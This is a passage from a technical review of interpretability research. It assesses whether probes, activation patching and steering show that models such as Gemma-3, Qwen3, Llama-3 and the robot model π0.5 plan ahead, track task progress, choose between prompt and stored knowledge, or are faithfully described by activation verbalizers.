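The probe could also have worked out moves from the map. Arghal and colleagues found that larger plan probes were not consistently better, which is evidence against the probe solving the whole maze. But even a small probe could learn that a goal above and to the right usually means "up" or "right", and the map probe had found the goal's rough position in activations from the same point. Asking the model to move away from the goal on half of the grids would help to separate the two, because the same map would then require different moves.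 (After the reasoning, the probe might instead be detecting a move that the model had already written down.)

Arghal and colleagues patched activations between pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or goal and so required different moves. Replacing activations in one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer did, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so that result mainly confirms that the model uses its input. The patching therefore doesn't settle whether the activity before the reasoning contains a plan that helps cause the moves.

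### Three grades of evidence in a robot model

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, propose three grades for claims about what a network represents:

1. Weak decodability: a linear probe works on new examples of a familiar kind.
2. Strong decodability: the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer after the experimenter changes an input on which the label depends.
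3. Steerability: changing the activity along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would if the label really had the new value.

They tested one signal, task progress, in π0.5, a model that turns camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction into movements. All the tasks were simulated. The label was 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T the total number of steps, so it fell from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

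A linear probe for progress easily reached the first grade, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. It failed to reach the second. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" but kept the images, the probe's output barely changed, so it seemed to be relying on the images alone.

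They then trained a new probe on a deeper layer, using examples with changed instructions, all labelled as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary examples was only 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability, although their definition rules out retraining. Because every mismatched example had the same label, the new probe may have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene. Testing it while the robot carried out the new instruction would show whether it measures progress on that task.

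In all ten episodes where the instruction named a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one. The network's activity therefore contained information about the new instruction that a probe could read but that did not redirect the arm.

Progress also failed the third grade. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the activity at the first layer to imitate a robot 20% further through its task. Probes on later layers detected no change, and the robot's movements did not come to resemble those of the later stage. They tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength. The change disappeared before the later layers, so the experiment doesn't show what altering progress there would do.

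At least part of the progress signal is probably a percept. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a weaker version of it in PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on, before any training on robot data. PaliGemma had no arm movements to plan, but a fruit close to a plate looks like a nearly finished task.

The grades can also be applied to the Sokoban and grid agents, although their experimenters did not use them:

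| Signal | Familiar inputs | Relevant input changed | Steering or patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future moves in Sokoban | Yes | Selected examples, in which walls appeared or disappeared | Yes for boxes; for the agent's own path, mainly on specially designed levels |
| Language model's map | Coarsely, with a non-linear probe | No separate test | No effect at a single layer |
| Language model's coming moves | Yes for the next move; weakly for longer plans | No separate test | No effect at a single layer |
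| Robot's task progress | Yes | Only with a retrained probe | No |

A probe can still be useful if it reads a percept. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a failure detector that compares decoded progress with the progress expected by that time. When they blurred the camera images, covered parts of them, or added noise or colour shifts, the decoded progress stalled. The detector ranked a disturbed episode above a normal one 96% of the time, compared with 89% for the best detector trained on examples of other disturbances.

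## Language models writing rhymes: a chosen word or the one just read

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end in a particular sound, so choosing the last word early would help a language model write one. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the example of a couplet that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and ends "and hoped that dawn would end the night." At the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme, a linear probe on the model's activity can already predict words like "night".

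A probe that predicts "night" from the activity at the line break may not be reading a plan, since the model has just read "fright". A couplet has the same flaw as task A, because the word just read and the word to come always share a sound. The probe could be using a memory of "fright", only the sound "-ight", or the chosen word "night", and only the chosen word would clearly be a plan.

### "Rabbit" or "habit"

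In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes in advance. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as millions of features. Few features are active at any moment, and many have a recognisable meaning. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) and *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) both describe the experiments.

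The model read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break between them, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they injected "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model ended the line with "green". In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for another word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

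The suppression experiment is much better evidence for a plan than a probe's accuracy. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so a memory of the sound can't explain why the model wrote "habit" when "rabbit" was suppressed. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed to suit the new ending. "Carrot" may have activated "rabbit" by association, but the experiment shows that the model was using "rabbit" either way.

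Lindsey and colleagues found features for the upcoming word in only about half of the poems. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. Neither the model nor the transcoder is public, so other researchers have turned to open models.

### Probes on three model families

Ma and Rui studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (connection weights). They had another model write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and recorded each studied model's activity as it wrote its own second line. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyming token, and tested them on the other 200.

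For comparison, they trained probes on 1,200 passages of ordinary text to predict tokens at various distances ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average, and the line-break probes predicted it far better than that.

So these models don't generally carry usable information about a word eight tokens ahead. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting the word just read in a couplet, because in ordinary text a word rarely determines the sound of another one eight tokens later. A closer control would put the same first lines into prose, where nothing has to rhyme. If a probe trained on couplets still predicted "-ight" words after "fright", it would be responding to "fright".

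Ma and Rui also compared probes at the line break with probes at the first token of the second line. The line-break probes did better, although the first token is closer to the rhyme and its probes should do slightly better if information simply builds up as the rhyme approaches. In Gemma-3, the line-break probes' largest advantage at any layer grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the largest models showed a clear advantage, but those with up to 8 billion parameters did not. Picking the layer with the biggest gap inflates these figures somewhat, since each depends on only 200 test couplets, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.38.

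The information at the line break may still be about "fright", the word just read, and not "night". Ma and Rui point out that the line break could collect information from the rhyme word that no later computation uses. At the rhyme word, probes did best in the early layers, where the activity mostly identifies the word. Much of the coming rhyme can therefore be predicted from the word just read, and a probe trained with only that word's identity as input would show how much.

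One could also collect many first lines that end in "fright", some of which lead the model to end the second line with "night" and others with "light". The word just read would be the same every time, so a probe that could tell the two endings apart would have to use something else, such as a chosen word or the subject of the first line.

### Replacing the activity at the line break

Ma and Rui used activation patching to test whether the models use the information the probes found. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the woman felt a sudden sense of "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. The two words in each pair have similar meanings but different sounds, so a new rhyme is unlikely to come from a change of topic. Each prompt also included the first three words of the second line.

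One layer at a time, they replaced the line-break activity in the "fright" run with that from the "fear" run, had the model finish the line 20 times, and counted how many lines rhymed with "fear". They repeated the test with the activity at the rhyme word.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the rhyme word worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. Patching at the line break became effective at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it changed the rhyme in 63% of samples (95% interval: 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui describe this as a handoff from the rhyme word to the line break.

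The other models showed no handoff. The difference is just as clear when every layer is patched at once:

| Model | Rhyme moved by patching at the rhyme word | Rhyme moved by patching at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The probes also found rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing it had almost no effect. These models seem to take the rhyme directly from "fright" when they need it. The line break could still be a backup, because patching it leaves "fright" in place and the model may use that word instead. Blocking the model's access to "fright" while patching the line break would test this.

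Patching shows that Gemma-3-27B uses information carried at the line break, but it doesn't show what that information is. The activity from the "fear" run might carry the word "fear", its sound, or a chosen rhyme such as "appear", and any of these would make the model rhyme with "fear".

### Five attention heads

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Ma and Rui looked for the heads that copy information about the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by the strength of their attention from the line break to the rhyme word. Replacing the top three together had almost no effect, but replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples.

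That experiment replaced the five heads' full outputs at the line break, including any information from tokens other than the rhyme word. To isolate the rhyme word's contribution, Ma and Rui ran the "fright" prompt with only the activity at the rhyme word replaced, and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal "fright" run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activity at the line break in the best layer. Inserting outputs from randomly chosen heads had no effect.

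All these figures come from the same five pairs of prompts. At layer 33, the success rate for patching the whole line break ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The uncertainty interval for the "90% of the effect" is so wide that it extends past 100%. The evidence that information moves to the line break is therefore stronger than the evidence that exactly these five heads move it for every rhyme.

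The heads copy from the word just read, which explains how its sound could reach the line break. The model might choose "night" before the copying, after it, or only at the end of the line.

### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues came to a much broader conclusion, that even models with 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes. They tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing". To steer a model from one family to another, they used the vector

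v = 1.5 × (average activity for the new family − average activity for the old one)

They calculated the averages from 85 first lines per family. They then added v at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and tested it on 20 new lines with 50 completions each.

Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced a correct one. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

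A plan should also affect the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested this by hiding the first lines and having a model fill in the last word of its own second lines again. For example, after "And stood for years, enduring every", the model may produce "trick" even though the first line, which ended in "brick", is hidden. All 23 models returned to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new family at a similar rate.

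Both results could occur without the model having chosen a rhyme word. Steering at the last word worked mainly in the lower layers, where it is close to changing the word the model has read. As with patching at the grid's tokens, this may only confirm that the model uses its input. A first line about a bird's wing also makes a second line about singing likely, whether or not the model has planned a rhyme. The steering vectors could encode subject matter as well as sound, because many lines ending in "-ight" are about light or darkness. This is less of a problem for Ma and Rui's pairs of similar words.

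In a smaller experiment, Maar and colleagues took first lines ending in "tight" and steered at the line break towards either "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. The sound "-ight" can't explain the change, because both words have it. But the steering vectors came from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so they may have encoded the idea of darkness or brightness. The result suggests that the line break in Gemma-3-27B carries information beyond the rhyme sound.

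### Planning and improvising

A model that improvises picks the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), sets out formal criteria for telling this from planning. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features much as a transcoder does. For a feature to count as a plan for a later word, it has to pass two tests:

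- **Future-token encoding:** the later word is among the words that the feature most directly promotes.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later word from the output.

A feature that promotes the word but affects the output only just before the word appears counts as improvisation.

Gemma-2-2B followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues found no feature that passed both tests. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step. Other features responded to sounds or to the idea of compulsion ("had to grab"), and the researchers suggest that these combined late to produce the rhyme.

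However, the encoding test looks for features that promote a particular word, so it would miss a plan that specified only a sound. It's also possible to infer a plan where there is none. In one programming task, Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature that promoted a later "1". The model then closed a bracket instead of writing a comma, and the "1" never appeared. But the closed bracket left no place for a "1", so its absence doesn't show that the model had planned it.

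Maar and colleagues used a control for this problem. They asked Gemma-3-27B how many keys were left and began its answer with "Now there". On one such prompt, steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and the number "1" in 58%, although the right answer was 3. When they supplied the word "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the changed verb didn't cause the changed number.

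Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the later word already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to it there. A rhyme is an intermediate case, since the prompt contains its sound but not the word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also require causal evidence of planning. They point out that a probe on a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on could predict many future tokens, although counting needs no plan. They define planning as having a representation of a later word that causes the model to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. Qwen3-14B met this standard on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and suppressing such features made it less likely to write "an" where "an" was correct. On couplets, Qwen3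 models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom used it to choose the words leading up to it.

Without using probes, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied how far ahead language models carry information in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They compressed the activity of small models into a limited set of codes and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. In sentences from an artificial grammar, activity before the output carried less information about later steps, falling to about a fifth of the initial level by the tenth token. In a path-finding task, this information stayed high, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate stop than for the first. How far ahead a model carries information therefore depends on the task, which fits Ma and Rui's contrast between couplets and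 ordinary text.

Like a probe's score, mutual information doesn't show that the model uses the information, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat it as a direct measure of planning. A model can also represent a possible output without having chosen it. In their study, the activity carried more information about a correct path that the model didn't take than about an unrelated wrong one. Similarly, both "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the model could write only one of them.

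### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | Verdict on couplets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70 billion parameters | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | All plan; two sizes of Gemma can clearly be steered at the line break |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14 billion | The rhyme is often present early but seldom shapes the line |
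| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Improvises on the carrot couplet |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | No sign of a rhyme plan at the line break |

The studies mostly agree about where the rhyme can be changed. Ma and Rui repeated their comparison using steering vectors like those of Maar and colleagues. At the line break, steering the middle layers of Gemma-3-27B changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of samples, while steering had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Both methods gave the same pattern across the three models, so the difference at the line break appears to come from the models rather than the method.

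Size alone can't explain that difference. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B and doesn't rely on the line break, while Gemma-2-9B is much smaller and can be steered at that position. Something in the design or training of the Gemma models may be responsible, but nobody has identified it.

The disagreement over whether small models plan has more to do with definitions and methods. For Maar and colleagues, any change at the end of the first line that predictably alters the later rhyme is evidence of a planning representation, even if the change is made at the word just read. Ma and Rui describe the same kind of result as a model relying on the rhyme word. Hanna and Ameisen disagree with Maar and colleagues about whether the coming rhyme shapes the rest of the line in Qwen3, but the two teams used different methods. One traced individual features, and the other measured how often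 a line led back to its rhyme.

Jacopin's experiments on Gemma-2-2B show that activity can carry information about a word without having much effect on the rhyme that follows. He used pairs of poems that were identical through the third line except for its last word, and replaced one poem's activity at the line break with the other's in every layer. The activity differed measurably between the two poems, so it carried information about the word just read. But the next line took on the other poem's rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%.

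He also shows how steering can produce a false success. Injecting "around" at the line break made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines. The number of lines ending in a rhyme for "around" rose from 21 to 38, but some ended with "around" again. Without those, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the rhyme word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either one alone, but did badly when they blocked both. The line break is therefore not the only source of the rhyme, even with the handoff.

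### A probe trained on words being read

None of these studies trained a probe on words as a model read them and then tested it at the line break. That would be equivalent to Henderson and colleagues' checkerboard localizer, except that a language model cannot read without also preparing its next word.

Maar and colleagues come closest to telling a chosen word from one just read, using a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-9B. The feature tends to fire on words that rhyme with "night", and in a sample of 100 couplets with "-ight" rhymes it also fired at the line break after the first line. It did not fire at the line break after the second line, although the model had just read another "-ight" word. A feature that only responded to the word just read should have fired at both line breaks, so this one's activity seems to depend on whether a rhyme is still to come. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B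 fired on the words but not at the line break.

They also steered Gemma-2-9B at the line break with the difference between this feature and one for words that rhyme with "deep". After a first line ending in "weep", 832 of 1,000 completions had an "-ight" rhyme. So a direction associated with reading "-ight" words can also influence what the model writes later. However, the autoencoder had not learned the feature from reading alone, and the feature identifies a sound, not a word. The model may be holding the sound of the last word in working memory for later use.

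Hanna and Ameisen's result for "accountant" suggests that a reading probe could also transfer to a planned word. The features that influenced the choice of article seemed to represent the word and were not specific to planning. The word did not appear in the prompt, although "financial records" could have evoked it.

A verse with alternating rhymes can separate the word just read from the word to come, which a couplet can't fully do. Suppose the first three lines end in "fright", "rain" and "light", and the fourth should rhyme with "rain". At the third line break, the model has just read "-ight", but the next line should end in "-ain". An experimenter could train a probe for these sounds on words in ordinary prose and then test it at that line break.

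| What the probe detects at the third line break | What this would show |
| --- | --- |
| "-ight" | The line break carries the sound just read, in a format shared with reading |
| "-ain" | The model has selected the sound it needs next, in a format shared with reading |
| Both | The line break carries both sounds, and patching would have to show which one affects the rhyme |
| Neither | The information is absent or has another format, which a probe retrained at the line break might detect |

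The "-ain" result could still reflect a memory of "rain" that the model has retrieved for later use. If a probe for individual words detected "pain" at the line break, and the model then ended the fourth line with "pain", a memory of "rain" would not explain the result. Patching between verses that end in different "-ain" words could then test whether the information the probe detected affects the ending.

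The test needs a model that can rhyme in this pattern. Llama-3.2-1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines when Jacopin gave it verses whose third line opened a new couplet. Gemma-3-27B would be a better choice because activity at its line break is known to affect the rhyme.

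## Language models answering from the prompt or from stored knowledge

A language model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France may have copied the word from its prompt or retrieved a fact learned in training. Text in the prompt is a percept, while a fact learned in training is stored knowledge rather than working memory.

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and then asks for the capital. The prompt and the model's stored knowledge both give the same answer, so a probe that detects "Paris" just before the model answers could be reading either one, as in task A.

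A false statement in the prompt shows whether a language model answers from the prompt or from stored knowledge. If the prompt contains "The capital of France is London", the model may answer "London", following the prompt, or "Paris", following its training. A probe for the answer doesn't reliably identify the source, because a "London" probe may respond to the word the model has just read even when the model goes on to answer "Paris". Researchers therefore train probes to predict the source itself. They label each question "prompt" or "stored knowledge" according to the model's answer, so the probe can use anything that makes the model more likely to answer from one source than the other.

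### Predicting the source

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*. They first had each model complete simple factual statements to find out what it had stored, right or wrong. Then they put a sentence contradicting the stored answer before the same statement, using one of the three answers to which the model gave the lowest probability. For example, Mistral-7B completed "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by" with "Microsoft". They discarded trials in which a model gave neither the stored answer nor the one in the prompt.

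The models usually followed the prompt, so Tighidet and colleagues balanced the two labels, which left about 2,000 prompts per model. To test transfer, they sorted the facts into eight groups, such as geography, products and religion, then trained linear probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth. The best probe used activations from the 15th layer of Pythia-1.4B at the words for the relation ("is owned by") and averaged 87%, against 50% by chance.

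So the difference between the sources is not specific to one kind of fact. The 87% is a rough figure because it is an average weighted by group size, and the groups range from 2,815 examples for geography to 6 for naming. Results also varied with the random sample used to balance the labels, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

The probe may be detecting how familiar the subject is to the model. Tighidet and colleagues found that models tended to use stored knowledge for subjects that appear often in a large collection of training text. Familiarity could predict the source in every group of facts, so transfer between groups doesn't rule out this explanation. As a control, they trained a probe on the first token of the prompt, and it scored about 50%. But in "Lisa Appignanesi has citizenship of Finland", activity at the first token can't depend on the surname. A better control would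 use the last token of the name, where the model has read the whole subject but not yet the false answer.

Their probes also beat chance when applied at the false answer itself, before the model had read the question. That seems early for the model to have settled on a source, and the result is consistent with a probe that detects how familiar or surprising the statement is.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes controls for another shortcut. If most training prompts with a passage have the label "prompt", a source probe may learn only to detect a passage. One control adds an irrelevant paragraph to questions the model can already answer. Another adds a paragraph that contains the right answer in an unrelated context. Examples with this second kind of paragraph are harder to label, because the model could copy the answer from it. The study also tests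 its probes on two outside question-answering datasets.

### Detecting a conflict

A probe can detect that the prompt contradicts stored knowledge without predicting which one the model will follow. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained one probe on Llama3-8B to detect the conflict and another to predict which source the model would use. They trained the conflict probe to distinguish passages that supported the model's stored answer from passages that contradicted it. At the last token of the prompt, this probe was at chance in the earliest layers and reached about 90% around layer 14. The source probe, which they trained only on conflicts, peaked at layer 16.

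Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after it detects the conflict. The two-layer gap is weak evidence for that order, because a linear probe's accuracy peaks where the label is easiest to read, and the network may have computed the label earlier. Patching activity at each layer would show where the choice can still change.

The conflict probe might also be detecting falsehood, like the probes used as lie detectors, because a passage that contradicts a correct stored answer is false. Researchers could separate the two by testing the probe on questions where the model has stored a wrong answer and the passage gives the right one.

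### One direction that switches the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a direction that controls whether a model answers from the prompt or from stored knowledge. They kept the false statement and the question fixed and changed only an instruction, which told the model either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model answered "Paris" after the first instruction and "London" after the second, so a model that always copied from the prompt would score 0%.

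They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and patched activity at the last token. Replacing the output of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the source of the answer. But the answer from the prompt had a low probability until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to carry the choice of source, while later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

Next, they searched layer 16 for a single direction that carries the choice. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activity for two prompts that differ only in the instruction, and let u be a vector of length 1. They replaced the part of h₁ that lies along u with the same part of h₂:

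patched h₁ = h₁ − u(u·h₁) + u(u·h₂)

They adjusted u until this patch made the model give the answer the other instruction called for. This means u had to change the output, not just predict a label as an ordinary probe's direction does.

To test the direction, they removed the instruction and set the value along u to 6 to make the model answer from the prompt, or to −6 to make it answer from stored knowledge. The model got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% with the written instruction. A single number can't contain the answers to all these questions, so the steering must be selecting between answers the model gets from elsewhere.

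The direction also worked in models other than the one Minder and colleagues found it in. In the same instruct model without their fine-tuning, steering with it gave 73%, far more than written instructions did. In the base model, which has no training in following instructions, steering gave 0% when the prompt contained only the statement and the question. With ten worked examples in the prompt, steering succeeded more often than written instructions did, so the 0% doesn't mean that the base model lacks the direction.

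Steering also transferred to facts that needed an extra step of reasoning and to arithmetic in which the prompt redefined a number, for example "5 = 9". Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 and Mistral. The models were generally better at following the prompt when they could copy the answer from it.

Minder and colleagues learned the direction u from instructions about which source to use, so it may not predict which source a model uses without being told. One could test this by measuring the value along u on Tighidet and colleagues' prompts, which contain no instruction. If that value predicted the source, the model would represent instructed and uninstructed choices at least partly in the same way.

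The choice at layer 16 may not be final either. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that silencing a small set of "entropy neurons" in the last layer changes whether models answer from the prompt or from stored knowledge. These neurons mainly adjust how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The effect of silencing them was larger than 99% of the effects in the control distribution. Because these neurons are in the last layer, a source probe in the middle layers could miss the change.

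Later studies build their directions differently. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) takes the difference between average activity on prompts with a conflict and on prompts without one, then uses it to steer the model towards either the prompt or stored knowledge. This vector could encode the presence of a conflict, as Zhao and colleagues' first probe does, so only steering can establish that it controls which source the model uses.

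A single direction also places the prompt and stored knowledge at opposite ends of one scale, so an answer that both sources support would look the same as one that neither supports. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) instead uses two dimensions, one for each source, and tracks them while a model writes an answer in several steps.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) studies cases where the prompt and stored knowledge agree, using passages that a model may already have learned. It compares how nine models continue Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, which were probably in their training data, with how they continue passages from after February 2018. Models released years later could have trained on the newer passages too, which would make the labels less reliable. The older and newer passages also differ in subject matter, so the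 study includes a control with passages on similar topics.

### Reasoning or recall

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared questions that need reasoning, such as "(5+2)*3", with questions that need recall, such as what the capital of the USA is. The researchers averaged the activity at the last token for each kind of question and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separated the two kinds in four model families, in both English and Chinese, and for both multiple-choice and open questions.

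They had GPT-4o score each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, from 0 (recall) to 1 (reasoning). They gave each of the other datasets a single label, counting school maths problems as reasoning and factual questions as recall. Activity along the direction correlated with GPT-4o's scores at 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B.

These labels describe the question, but the model may not have answered it in the expected way. For example, it could have memorized the answer to a maths problem. GPT-4o based its scores on the questions, so the correlations show only that the model's activity reflects something GPT-4o can estimate from the same text.

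A direction that appears to separate reasoning from recall could instead be tracking vocabulary. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested 400 questions on the small model Qwen3-0.6B. A single direction separated reasoning from recall with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the words in the questions, with no access to the model, reached 96%. Question length alone gave about 96.5% accuracy in an earlier comparison, and still gave 65% after Nabi matched the lengths of the two sets. Hong and colleagues' results across languages make English vocabulary an unlikely explanation, but the direction could still be detecting numbers, which maths problems contain in any language.

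Difficulty is another possibility. Hong and colleagues report each model's accuracy before steering, which allows a rough check:

| Questions | Label | LLaMA3-8B | OLMo2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro, recall part | Recall | 41.1% | 19.4% |
| PopQA (facts) | Recall | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| C-Eval (Chinese humanities) | Recall | 45.2% | 26.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | Reasoning | 24.2% | 11.3% |
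| GSM8K (school maths) | Reasoning | 49.0% | 11.5% |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | Reasoning | 28.5% | 10.1% |

LLaMA3-8B did better on GSM8K than on any recall set, so a direction that tracked difficulty should have put GSM8K on the recall side. In OLMo2-7B, every reasoning set was harder than every recall set, so difficulty could explain the whole separation between reasoning and recall. The comparison is crude because guessing raises scores on multiple-choice questions, and within MMLU-Pro the reasoning questions were harder for both models.

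Steering along the direction raised accuracy on most datasets. For LLaMA3-8B, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 33.4% to 35.6% on PopQA. But Hong and colleagues chose the sign of the steering from the dataset's label and tuned its strength on validation questions. The gains show that the direction affects answers, but they don't identify what it encodes. In another test, steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21% on 184 questions the model had previously got wrong. Accuracy on these questions could not fall, and any disturbance that changes answers could have produced some of the rise.

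Their test with GSM-Symbolic is more informative. This dataset takes problems from GSM8K and changes details such as the numbers, so the wording stays nearly the same but the old answer no longer works. Steering away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on the changed problems than on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the originals in training and could recall them. Question type can't explain this difference, but difficulty still might, since a disturbance could reduce accuracy more on problems the model barely solves. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test that. One could also measure the value along the direction for each original and its changed versions, without steering.

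Hong and colleagues' direction may overlap with the one for the source of the answer, because a maths problem includes its numbers in the prompt, while a recall question requires the model to supply the fact. Testing their direction on knowledge conflicts would show whether the two overlap, since every question there asks for a fact and only the source of the answer varies.

### Models that describe activations in words

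A verbalizer is a second language model that receives activations from the model under study, called the target, and describes them or answers questions about them. Unlike a probe, it does not need labels chosen in advance, but it has stored knowledge of its own. Suppose the target processes the text "United States" and the verbalizer, asked about the currency, answers "dollar". The verbalizer might have decoded "dollar" from the target's activations, or it might have decoded only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

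*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two methods. LIT fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without that training. On six kinds of facts, with Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. Llama-3.1-8B also scored 64% when it received the original text and no activations. Ministral-8B scored 68% with the text alone and 61% with LIT.

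Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the target's activity. An ordinary Llama model given only this reconstruction did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of facts. A verbalizer could therefore succeed on these tests by recovering the prompt and answering from its own stored knowledge.

They separated the two models' knowledge by inventing people with attributes such as a favourite food and training only the target on their biographies. When the names and attributes were both made up, neither method got any attribute right. In another version, they shuffled realistic attributes between people, so a name no longer hinted at the person's country. The verbalizers' answers then matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

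They also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer on invented people whom the target had never encountered. LIT still gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing explains some of the successes (LIT's 12% for countries is close to one in ten), but it is a less likely explanation for 45%.

The verbalizers' failures on invented people may be partly due to the target. On a larger set of such people, a linear probe on the target's activity scored only 18% to 38%, again with at most ten possible values per attribute. The target may have learned the attributes, but in a form that is hard to read from its activity at that point.

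Newer verbalizers face the same problem. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training a verbalizer partly to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the position the activations came from. Training it to predict the earlier tokens directly rewards recovering the prompt. A verbalizer's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the activations lack it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) treats whether a concept is present in the activations and whether the oracle can name it as separate questions.

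Natural language autoencoders use one model to describe a target model's activation in words and another to try to rebuild the activation from that description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that much of their success comes from "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt". Such a summary can help rebuild the activation even if it reveals nothing that the target model added.

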